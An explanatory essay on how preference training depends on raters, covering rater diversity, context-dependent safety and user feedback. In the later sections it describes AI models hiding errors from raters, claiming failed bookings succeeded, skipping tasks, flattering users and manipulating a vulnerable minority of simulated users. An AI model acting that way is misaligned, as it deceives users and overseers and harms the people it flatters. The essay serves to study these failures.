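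On average, only 15% of sets of four answers generated in the usual way included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values. If each answer were independent and every request alike, that 15% would mean about 4% of individual answers were traditional. Raising the models' "temperature", a setting that makes their choice of words more random, didn't reliably help and changed the wording more than the values.

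### Generating more varied answers

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose making the candidate answers depend on one another, so that including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. They asked a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. The model could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

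To test whether this helps training, the team built three sets of candidate responses to the opening prompts from PRISM. The first came from sampling a single model repeatedly, the second consisted of PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third came from a single model asked for diverse values. GPT-4o then played a rater who always preferred one end of a dimension, such as traditional values. With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the preferred values more than the original model in only about half of cases, roughly what chance would produce. With the third set, they did so in about 70–90% of cases.

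GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would be happier. But it isolates the effect of the candidate answers, since the simulated rater's preference stayed the same throughout.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of about 233,000 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Raters were paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. For the first message of each conversation, they chose among three deliberately varied answers and one default answer. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people's preferences differ on the same prompt.

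Even a varied set of candidate answers differs only in the ways that a person thought of or a model generated. Four answers about the dizzy father could range from devout to secular without any of them including a question about which tablet he takes.

### Can a values survey replace raters?

Community Alignment covers five countries, and PRISM is heavily weighted towards Britain and the US. To reach more people, in *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) started from the Integrated Values Survey, which records the views of nationally representative samples in 92 countries on matters such as family, work and religion. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only questions about how people ought to live or act.

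Language models then turned each person's survey replies into imagined requests for advice, each with one answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they wouldn't. For example, someone who said in the survey that family mattered more than work might become a user deciding whether to accept a job far from their parents. This produced about 500,000 synthetic comparisons. The respondents never saw them, so PLURAL contains predictions of their preferences rather than ratings.

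These predictions retained a good deal of information about where people lived. For a group of five countries, a simple statistical model identified a respondent's country 89% of the time from the original survey replies and 78% of the time from the synthetic comparisons, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that the five countries in their survey looked much alike, but they asked about everyday tasks and looked at two dimensions, whereas PLURAL uses many replies per person to questions about values. Nationality may matter a lot for questions about duties to elderly parents but very little for requests for a packing list.

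Agarwal and colleagues trained a version of a small Llama model for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared the models' answers with scores from GLOBE, a separate study of culture based on middle managers. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by only 1.4–6.3%.

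The team also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. Participants picked the newly trained model's answer over the original model's with an estimated probability of 66%. The figure was above 70% in India and Japan. In Brazil it was 58%, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from chance. These results may overstate the new model's advantage, because the researchers used the 36 prompts on which the two models differed most. People may also recognise an answer as typical of their country without wanting it.

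The five models also differed far less than the countries did, keeping only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles after DPO. Training the models to imitate the preferred answers, without using the rejected ones, kept 30%, so some of the loss came from DPO rather than from the data.

A model that reflected national opinion more accurately wouldn't necessarily be better. If a survey respondent thought that men had more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains comparisons that favour that view. Agarwal and colleagues leave it to others to decide what to do with such data. A woman in that respondent's country who asks a chatbot about applying for a job might reasonably object to advice based on average national opinion.

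### How well does a person's group predict their judgement?

Matching raters to users by age, gender or ethnicity assumes that these characteristics help predict how a person will judge an answer. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) found that they help very little. The researchers combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating, sometimes giving it the rater's age, gender, race and education, and sometimes an identifying number for the rater.

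When the test involved new texts but familiar raters, the demographic details improved the predictions a little and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the details to the number made no substantial difference. When the test involved raters the model had never encountered, the demographic details gave almost no advantage over the text alone. (The numbers couldn't have helped here, because they were new too.)

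Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographic details had helped the model mainly with raters who had a unique combination of characteristics. If only one person in the data is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. This suggests that the model hadn't learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate texts.

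These results are compatible with the group differences that Ali and colleagues measured. Suppose 52.5% of women and 47.5% of men prefer answer A to answer B. Guessing a person's choice from their gender would be right 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet switching from an all-male to an all-female pool would change the majority preference from B to A, and optimisation could amplify the change. Ali and colleagues found gaps of a few points in their experiments, which suggests that the effect can be modest in practice.

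Other characteristics might predict ratings better than the four that Orlikowski and colleagues tested. They cite earlier research in which raters' backgrounds mattered most when a text concerned their own group, such as when LGBTQ people judged homophobic content. In other work they cite, raters' attitudes towards the subject were more informative than their demographics. A rater pool balanced on age, gender, race and education could easily contain nobody who has looked after an ageing parent.

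Knowing individual raters well doesn't fully solve the problem either, because most users have never rated anything. A developer would have to ask these users what they prefer, or infer it from how they use the chatbot.

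## What is lost when the rater is not the person who must live with the answer?

A rater could match a user in age, income and years spent caring for a parent, and still not know which tablet her father takes. The rater also won't have to drive him to hospital if the answer turns out badly. A developer can make up for part of the rater's lack of knowledge by sharing more about the user, but it can't easily make raters live with the result. Researchers have measured the loss of knowledge fairly directly, but nearly all the evidence about the effect of having a stake in the answer comes from outside AI.

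### Guessing what a user wanted

Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked outsiders to judge conversations as if they were the user. 39 people held 314 conversations with chatbots and scored how much they liked each one from one to five. Half the conversations were about a personal emotional experience and half about a factual topic, such as the piano. For 96 of the conversations, three outsiders read the transcript and answered the same questions.

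The outsiders' average scores correlated only weakly with the users', at 0.35 for factual conversations and 0.14 for emotional ones, and the second correlation could be due to chance. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave a conversation the lowest possible score, while the outsiders gave it 3.67 on average. The outsiders also disagreed a lot with one another, so some of the gap is probably noise.

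Professionals did better on an easier question in *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). Three people with call-centre experience each read 50 responses from a Chinese AI assistant and judged whether the user had been satisfied. They were right 66%, 68% and 74% of the time. Half the users had been satisfied, so random guessing would score 50%. The researchers had kept only cases with a fairly clear signal, so typical ones may be harder to judge.

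Nobody could predict users perfectly, because people don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose which of two answers they would rather receive, then chose again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose everyone has the same probability p of choosing their usual favourite each time. The chance of two matching choices is then p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.68 when p is 0.8. An outsider who knew everyone's usual favourite would still predict only 80% of choices correctly. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten people, but it suggests that distance didn't cause all of the call-centre workers' errors.

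Raters may do slightly better when they resemble the user. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 123 people label the emotions in their own social media posts, then asked outsiders to label the same posts. Averaged across emotions, outsiders who shared the poster's age group, gender and race identified 29% of the emotions the posters had reported, compared with 24% for outsiders who differed on at least two of these. Rating a chatbot's answer is a different task, but it also involves guessing somebody's state of mind from a short text.

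Raters may judge results less accurately when they don't know everything the user needs. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), an AI system played a user who asked an agent to do tasks on a computer, then rated the results against everything the task required. Two people rated the same results without seeing the full requirements. They agreed more with an AI judge that was also outside the conversation than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings better separated successes from failures. So agreement among outside raters may only show that they lack the same information.

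Some researchers have given up on having outsiders judge correctness. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of developers' conversations with a coding assistant, had labellers record whether the user seemed satisfied instead. According to its instructions, correctness is extremely hard to assess without fully understanding the user's intent and task.

### The same answer, with and without the user's circumstances

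An answer can be safe for most people and dangerous for a few. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) calls such an answer "user-specific unsafe". The breezy answer to the daughter's question could be an example, since the danger of skipping a few doses depends on the tablet and the patient.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge misses when it doesn't know who is asking. They wrote questions about health and money that anyone might ask and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The most vulnerable had several problems that made one another worse, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic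 user and once given a client's profile.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 5 (safe) | 5 to 6 |
| Medium | about 5 | about 5 for money, 4 for health |
| High | about 5 | about 3 (somewhat unsafe) |

The top row shows that the judge didn't simply find more faults whenever it had more to read. For people with few problems, the generic score was slightly too cautious.

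Kempermann and colleagues tested whether users could close the gap by explaining their situation. They added one, three or five facts from each profile to the question and collected new answers. They chose the facts from two rankings, one by professionals of how much each fact mattered for safe advice and one by ordinary users of how likely they would be to mention it. The rankings shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health and 3.75 for money. With more facts in the question, scores for the most vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but a judge without the full profile still rated the answers about one point safer than a judge with it.

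Human judges may react less strongly. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on whether the person has a condition such as high blood pressure. Language models invented follow-up questions and plausible user replies. Online raters and AI judges then compared answers from three pairs of models, with or without this context.

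When the answers stayed the same, context raised agreement among the human raters by 3 to 5 percentage points, which could be chance. Context changed which model the AI judges preferred in all three pairs, but didn't change the human raters' preferred model in any of them. It made both kinds of judge less likely to justify their choices by style or length, but the human raters who received context also had to check each answer against it before choosing, which might have focused their attention.

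Human raters might lower their scores by less than the two points that Kempermann and colleagues found, since AI judges were more sensitive to context than people. But people might react more to a chronic illness than to things like budget or level of detail, which made up most of the context in Malaviya and colleagues' experiment. Kempermann and colleagues also didn't check o3's scores against experts. A judge who knows nothing about the user will probably overrate some answers to vulnerable people, but we don't know by how much when the judge is human.

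Giving raters a profile wouldn't be enough to fix the trained model. If the rater knows that the father has a heart condition but the reward model receives only the question, the condition becomes more hidden context that the reward model averages over. The chatbot needs the information too. In Malaviya and colleagues' experiment, human raters' preferred model changed in two of the three pairs when the models got the context before answering. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) tested models that can interpret images and found that all eight gave safer answers when told about the user's background.

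A rater who knows nothing about the user can still reward an answer for asking for missing information. In the father's case, the careful answer asked which tablet he takes. A rater can see why that question is useful if she realises that the right advice depends on which tablet it is.

### When the rater sees only part of what the model did

Raters can also lack information about the model's own actions. An assistant may search the web, run programs and edit files before it replies, and the rater may see only the reply or a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what preference training does in this situation. Their imagined rater has the right values and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, so her limited view is the only problem. She considers everything that might have produced what she sees and judges it by its expected value:

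apparent value = Σ (probability she gives to each possibility) × (value of that possibility)

Training then maximises the apparent value of the model's behaviour instead of its actual value. This is true of DPO as well as RLHF.

One example shows how a model can learn to hide failures. An assistant has to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater reads the log, but the assistant can add a command that discards error messages. If the log never mentions CUDA, the assistant may have failed and hidden the error, or it may not have tried.

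Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6, not trying is worth 0, and a failure with a visible error is worth −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, because somebody will have to work out later what went wrong. If installation succeeds half the time, the actual values are

openly: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1

with errors hidden: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5

The rater thinks there is only a 10% chance that silence means a hidden failure, so she values silence at 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. She therefore values hiding errors at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 2.75 and installing openly at 1, so training favours hiding errors. Training would favour installing openly only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 80%.

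Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The model's behaviour looks better to the rater than the best behaviour would, and she overestimates it more. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model intends to deceive. A chatbot that tried and failed to open the leaflet for the father's tablet could learn, in the same way, to answer without mentioning the failure.

In another example, the assistant has to install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful installation adds nothing to the log, and a failure produces an error. A rater who suspects that an empty log hides a failure can end up rewarding the assistant for producing a detailed log that proves the installation worked, even though people would rather not read it.

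Suppose a quiet success is worth 4, a success with a long log is worth 3, a failure is worth −2, and skipping the task is worth 0. Attempts to install NumPy succeed 80% of the time. The table shows what each action is worth and how it looks to two raters. When the log shows nothing, the suspicious rater thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant installed NumPy, and the trusting rater thinks there is a 90% chance.

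| Action | Actual value | Looks to suspicious rater | Looks to trusting rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Install with a long log | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 1.0 | 3.6 |

The best option is to do the installation quietly, but neither rater teaches the assistant to do that. The suspicious rater teaches it to write long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, which means giving up some real value so that the rater doesn't underestimate the work. With the trusting rater, the assistant learns to skip the installation, because skipping it always produces no output, which reassures the rater.

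Lang and colleagues prove that such training can go wrong in only two ways, deceptive inflation and overjustification, when what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If the behaviour that looks best isn't actually best, and the best behaviour doesn't look equally good, the trained model must show at least one of them.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for those beliefs. The raters' choices contain enough information to recover the actual values in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example, where a success looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour. A version that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

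The raters in these tests were simulated too, and developers rarely know what real raters believe. But Wen and colleagues' experiments with hurried readers and programmers provide some evidence from real people that training can increase approval without increasing correctness. Replacing raters with users wouldn't necessarily help, because most users don't see the assistant's hidden steps either. Users may find out later that CUDA doesn't work, which is one argument for hindsight feedback.

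### Beliefs about what the model can do

Raters may also judge an action by what they expect the model to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for an excellent driver and worse for a poor one. A rater who overestimates the car's skill will prefer the cliff road, and training may then produce a car that drives off the cliff.

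To test whether beliefs like this affect real ratings, the researchers recruited people to compare videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crashes preferred the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no introductory video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident about. This is modest evidence that beliefs about an agent's ability can change preferences, and the task was quite unlike rating text.

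Dandekar and colleagues also simulated an agent that sometimes moved at random near a cliff, with raters who assumed various levels of randomness. At three of the agent's four actual levels of randomness, it did best when raters assumed the correct level. At the other, it did best when they assumed it never moved at random.

The same mechanism could affect ratings of a chatbot. A rater who trusts the model to detect danger signs later in the conversation might prefer a short first answer about the tablets, without a warning. If the model wouldn't detect them, the first answer should have included the warning. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about a model's known limitations, or regularly showing them examples of its current behaviour.

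### Being paid for a rating and living with the result

Pay gives raters a stake in their work, but it usually depends on their ratings and not on how the answers affect users. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that companies mainly check quality by comparing raters' choices with an expert's, and proposes checking whether raters agree with themselves instead. A rater who reliably prefers the friendlier answer would pass that test regardless of what happened to the people who followed the advice.

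*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) offered 90 raters a bonus for getting every check question right. The check questions were comparisons in which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99% of being better. Such questions can catch raters who aren't reading, but they can't reward anyone for noticing a danger that most people miss, because a reward model is unlikely to assign such a high probability when an answer has that kind of problem. The experiment compared two types of check question and had no group without a bonus, so it doesn't show how much the money improved judgement.

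A rater trying to match a reference label may choose differently from one trying to avoid harm. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that the expert preferred the breezy answer, and a 10% chance that following it would make the father fall. If her bonus depends on agreeing with the expert, she should pick the breezy answer. If he were her own father, a 10% chance of a fall would easily outweigh a warmer tone. Pay that depends on finishing quickly gives her another reason not to look into the risk.

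Paying for agreement still makes sense when raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, one of the three roles that Coyne distinguishes.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people rate chatbot answers differently when they have to live with the one they choose. Three lines of research outside AI are relevant, but only as analogies.

Relatives who make medical decisions for patients often misjudge what the patients want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations and their relatives or other representatives tried to predict the answers. The predictions were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative or the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand. These people knew the patient and usually cared a great deal, so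 having a stake in somebody's welfare doesn't guarantee knowing what they want. A rater who doesn't know the user has neither advantage, although most questions to a chatbot are much less difficult than whether to accept life support.

Economists have found that people tend to overstate what they would pay for something when the choice is hypothetical. Murphy and colleagues (2005) put the median overstatement at about 35% across 28 studies. Holt and Laury (2002) had people choose between safer and riskier lotteries. As the real prizes grew, participants became much more cautious, but larger imaginary prizes had little effect. A rater who considers which answer she would rather receive is also making a hypothetical choice. If the comparison holds, she may give too little weight to a small chance of serious harm.

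Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that financial incentives most often made no difference to average performance. They helped mainly on tasks where extra effort produces better answers. By analogy, a bonus might persuade a rater to check whether a claim about blood pressure tablets is true, but she still wouldn't know which tablet the father takes.

A direct test would have to separate the effect of having to live with the answer from the effect of knowing what the user wants. Researchers could ask people who have already booked a trip to choose between two AI-written itineraries, and tell half of them that they must follow the one they pick. Both halves would know their own tastes and budgets equally well, so any difference between their choices would come from having to follow the itinerary. Researchers could then ask strangers to choose for the same travellers,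 to see how much knowing the traveller's tastes and budget matters.

### The case for a detached rater

Having a stake can also distort judgement. The daughter may want to hear that skipping the tablet is fine, because she would have one less thing to worry about tonight. If she rates the answers, she might reward the one that tells her so. A paid rater has no such hope and isn't the person being flattered. Researchers have measured how users respond to flattery, which is relevant to whether users would give better feedback than paid raters.

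Some psychology research supports detachment, again by analogy. Grossmann and Kross (2014) asked people to think about a partner's infidelity, either in their own relationship or in a friend's. Those who considered a friend's relationship reasoned more wisely, for example by recognising the limits of what they knew and considering other points of view. The difference disappeared when people thought about their own relationship as an outsider would.

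A rater's detachment may be most useful when an answer affects someone outside the conversation. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter to make a tenant leave early, and one of two drafts implies a legal threat that the landlord can't carry out. The landlord might well prefer that draft because it is more likely to work. If developers trained the model only on the preferences of people like him, it would write such letters more often. A rater who gains nothing from the tenant's departure is freer to object to the threat.

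She might not object, though. Her detachment removes a reason to side with the landlord without making her think about the tenant. If she has only a few minutes and earns a bonus for matching a reference label, she may choose the more fluent draft. Developers would need to ask raters explicitly about harm to other people and use reference labels that account for it.

Raters can be detached and still be well informed. Courts exclude jurors who have an interest in a case, then spend days presenting evidence to those who remain. Similarly, Kempermann and colleagues' AI judge had nothing to lose from bad advice, but it scored the answers as riskier when it received a vulnerable client's profile. Showing such profiles to human raters raises the same privacy problem as Project Lily's summaries.

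## Do users give better feedback than paid raters?

The daughter can check which tablets her father takes and is affected by the answer, so she seems a better judge of it than any paid rater. Her thumbs-up also costs the developer nothing. According to *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), companies also have a commercial reason to train on such clicks, because satisfied users tend to use the product more.

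Users are better placed than raters to judge whether an answer did what they asked. But they are often worse at noticing when an answer flatters them, and they have little reason to object to answers that harm other people. Most of the evidence from 2024 to 2026 suggests that training a model to win users' immediate approval is risky, though some ways of learning from users look much safer than others.

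### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

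Changes to a reward that each look harmless can do harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the original reward scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. If the drift penalty β is 0.1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a model trained with any one of the changes gives the candid answer more than 99% of the time. With two changes it does so 88% of the time, and with all three, 12%.

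The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

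The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked the answers, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers, who weren't relying on ChatGPT for advice about their own lives, had spotted something wrong.

OpenAI monitored how people used the update and what they said about it for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So feedback from a much larger group of users probably helped reveal the problem that the small test had missed.

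OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give direct feedback. OpenAI had said in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

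This episode doesn't prove that thumbs-up data makes models sycophantic, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report a test of the reward based on thumbs ratings alone. The episode is better evidence that users' approval can't be the main check on a model trained to get that approval.

### People give agreement high marks

Experiments can separate the effect of agreement from the other changes in a model update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

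The team then asked 800 people in the US to recall a real conflict, such as one about excluding somebody, and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a version of GPT-4o that endorsed their actions, and the other half to one that disapproved. People who talked to the agreeable version felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated the chatbot's answers about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

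In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict, read either a critical or an agreeable response, and wrote a letter to the other person involved. After a critical response, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

These experiments had no neutral version. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, the researchers instructed the disapproving chatbot to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the difference may come from the harsh chatbot pushing people to apologise rather than the agreeable one discouraging them. Nobody established who had been at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions and letters, not what people later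 did.

For preference training, though, the important result is the ratings, which would teach a model to agree.

The ratings also raise a problem for paid raters. People who only imagined being in the conflict rated the agreeable response 0.64 points higher in one experiment and 0.90 points higher in the other, compared with 0.46 for people discussing their own conflicts. The conflicts differed, so we can't conclude that imagining makes the bias worse, but imagining clearly didn't remove it. OpenAI once suggested that InstructGPT's raters decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive, which may have encouraged them to favour flattery too.

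Paid workers can reward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data and found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a worker chose. However, these workers had written the messages themselves, so they were the users being agreed with. The result shows that people can favour agreement even when they are paid, but not that raters favour it as much when they read a stranger's conversation.

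### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Cheng and colleagues created their sycophantic chatbot for an experiment, but Anthropic has studied ordinary use of its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might leave people less in control of their own lives. They distinguished three ways this could happen. Claude might confirm a person's false belief, such as that their neighbours are spying on them. It might make moral judgements for them, for example by declaring their partner toxic. Or it might make decisions for them, for example by writing every message they send to somebody they are dating.

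An AI classifier rated how serious these risks were in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale. The most common severe risk, to people's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

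To find out whether users disliked such conversations, the team examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

When there were signs that harm had actually happened, the pattern changed in some cases but not others. If a user had apparently sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, the share of thumbs-up was well below average. But if a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, the share was still above average, and most of these users expressed no regret. Users gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm, and someone who has come to believe that the neighbours are spying on them has no reason to mark Claude down for agreeing.

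High ratings don't prove that the riskier conversations were bad for people. Somebody who struggles to write a difficult message may have good reason to be glad of the help. The users also rated conversations as a whole, without seeing what a more cautious Claude would have written, which they might have preferred.

The same researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a person's judgement and generated 32 answers to each. Picking the answers the reward model scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. That is better than thumbs-up data alone might suggest, but still not good, because the reward model did little to discourage such answers. The prompts were artificial and the AI grader was inconsistent, so this is only a rough comparison.

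### A model that learns whom to manipulate

Williams and colleagues tested what would happen if a developer trained a model on thumbs-up data and little else. They used simulated users, since deploying such a model to real ones would be expensive and possibly unethical. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the ones that the simulated users had especially liked or disliked. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), suits thumbs-up data because it can learn from one answer marked good or bad, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula needs two answers to the same prompt.

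The simulated users talked to the model in four settings, and it learned a different way to win approval in each.

| Setting | Why honesty cost approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wanted support for doing something harmful, such as returning to drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip | The booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
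| Advice on a risky choice | The user would enjoy it at first and rate later answers higher | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | The user held a strong view | To agree, however extreme the view |

The booking results are what Lang and colleagues' analysis would predict, since these users couldn't see everything the model did.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the mix of users so that only 2% would reward the model for encouraging something harmful. The model learned to do this with those 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

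This happened even though 98% of the feedback favoured good behaviour. In the college example, low-income students lost out because they were outnumbered and the model couldn't tell them apart from anyone else. Here the prompts described each user's character, so the model could answer the two groups differently. In the formula for the best model, the probability of an answer depends on its reward for that particular prompt, not on how many other people send different prompts, so the sensible majority's feedback can't outweigh the others'. Williams and colleagues report that the effect persisted even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible, as long as something distinguished them.

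Standard tests often missed the change. When only 2% of users could be swayed, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the test scores but didn't help much otherwise, even when it made up to 75% of the training data. Having another AI model discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead.

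The experiment shows that training can produce this behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it, because the researchers decided how their simulated users would react. The models were also small; the largest had 27 billion parameters. A commercial developer would normally combine user feedback with other rewards, as OpenAI did.

One advantage of paid raters is that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Williams and colleagues note an exception for raters who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, because their messages reveal something about them.

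### Comparing the two pools

Like users' ratings, paid raters' ratings have problems. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers one of the more direct comparisons of the two. It analyses several public datasets, including votes by users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and choices by paid raters.

Their method doesn't require anyone to guess beforehand what people care about. For each dataset, a small neural network called a sparse autoencoder summarizes how the two answers in each comparison differ, using 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, and the team estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

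| Who chose | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of winning | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena users | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| LMArena users | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points | 45% |
| Anthropic's workers, 2022 | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points | 9% |
| Anthropic's workers, 2022 | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points | 23% |
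| Anthropic's workers, 2022 | Gives advice without asking a clarifying question | +7 points | 24% |
| Community Alignment raters | Sounds optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 points | 10% |

Refusing was the most unpopular feature among LMArena users. In the comparisons where it was strongest, Movva and colleagues found answers that had rightly refused a toxic request, often beside one that had complied. They then trained a reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. It scored 8.9%, while guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where the feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no detectable loss elsewhere.

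These votes may accurately reflect what people wanted. Somebody who asks for an abusive message about a colleague will prefer the model that writes one, and the colleague doesn't get a vote. As with the landlord's letter, a detached rater should have an advantage here.

The advantage in the table is probably exaggerated, though. When collecting data on harmful behaviour, Anthropic told its workers to pick the more harmful answer, and then treated the other one as better. LMArena's users got no such instruction, so much of the gap on refusals could come from the task rather than from who was doing it. A company that asked its users which answer was more harmful might get much more cautious data.

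Paid raters' preferences have problems too. Anthropic's workers disliked uncertainty and preferred advice that came without a clarifying question. They would have been less likely to choose the careful answer about the blood pressure tablets, which began by asking which one the father took. Raters for Community Alignment preferred optimistic answers that left out criticism, whereas people voting on Reddit replies tended to favour a critical stance. Reddit voters are mostly reading replies to somebody else's question, so this fits the idea that people value criticism more when it isn't aimed at them. But the evidence is only suggestive, because the datasets had different prompts and candidate answers.

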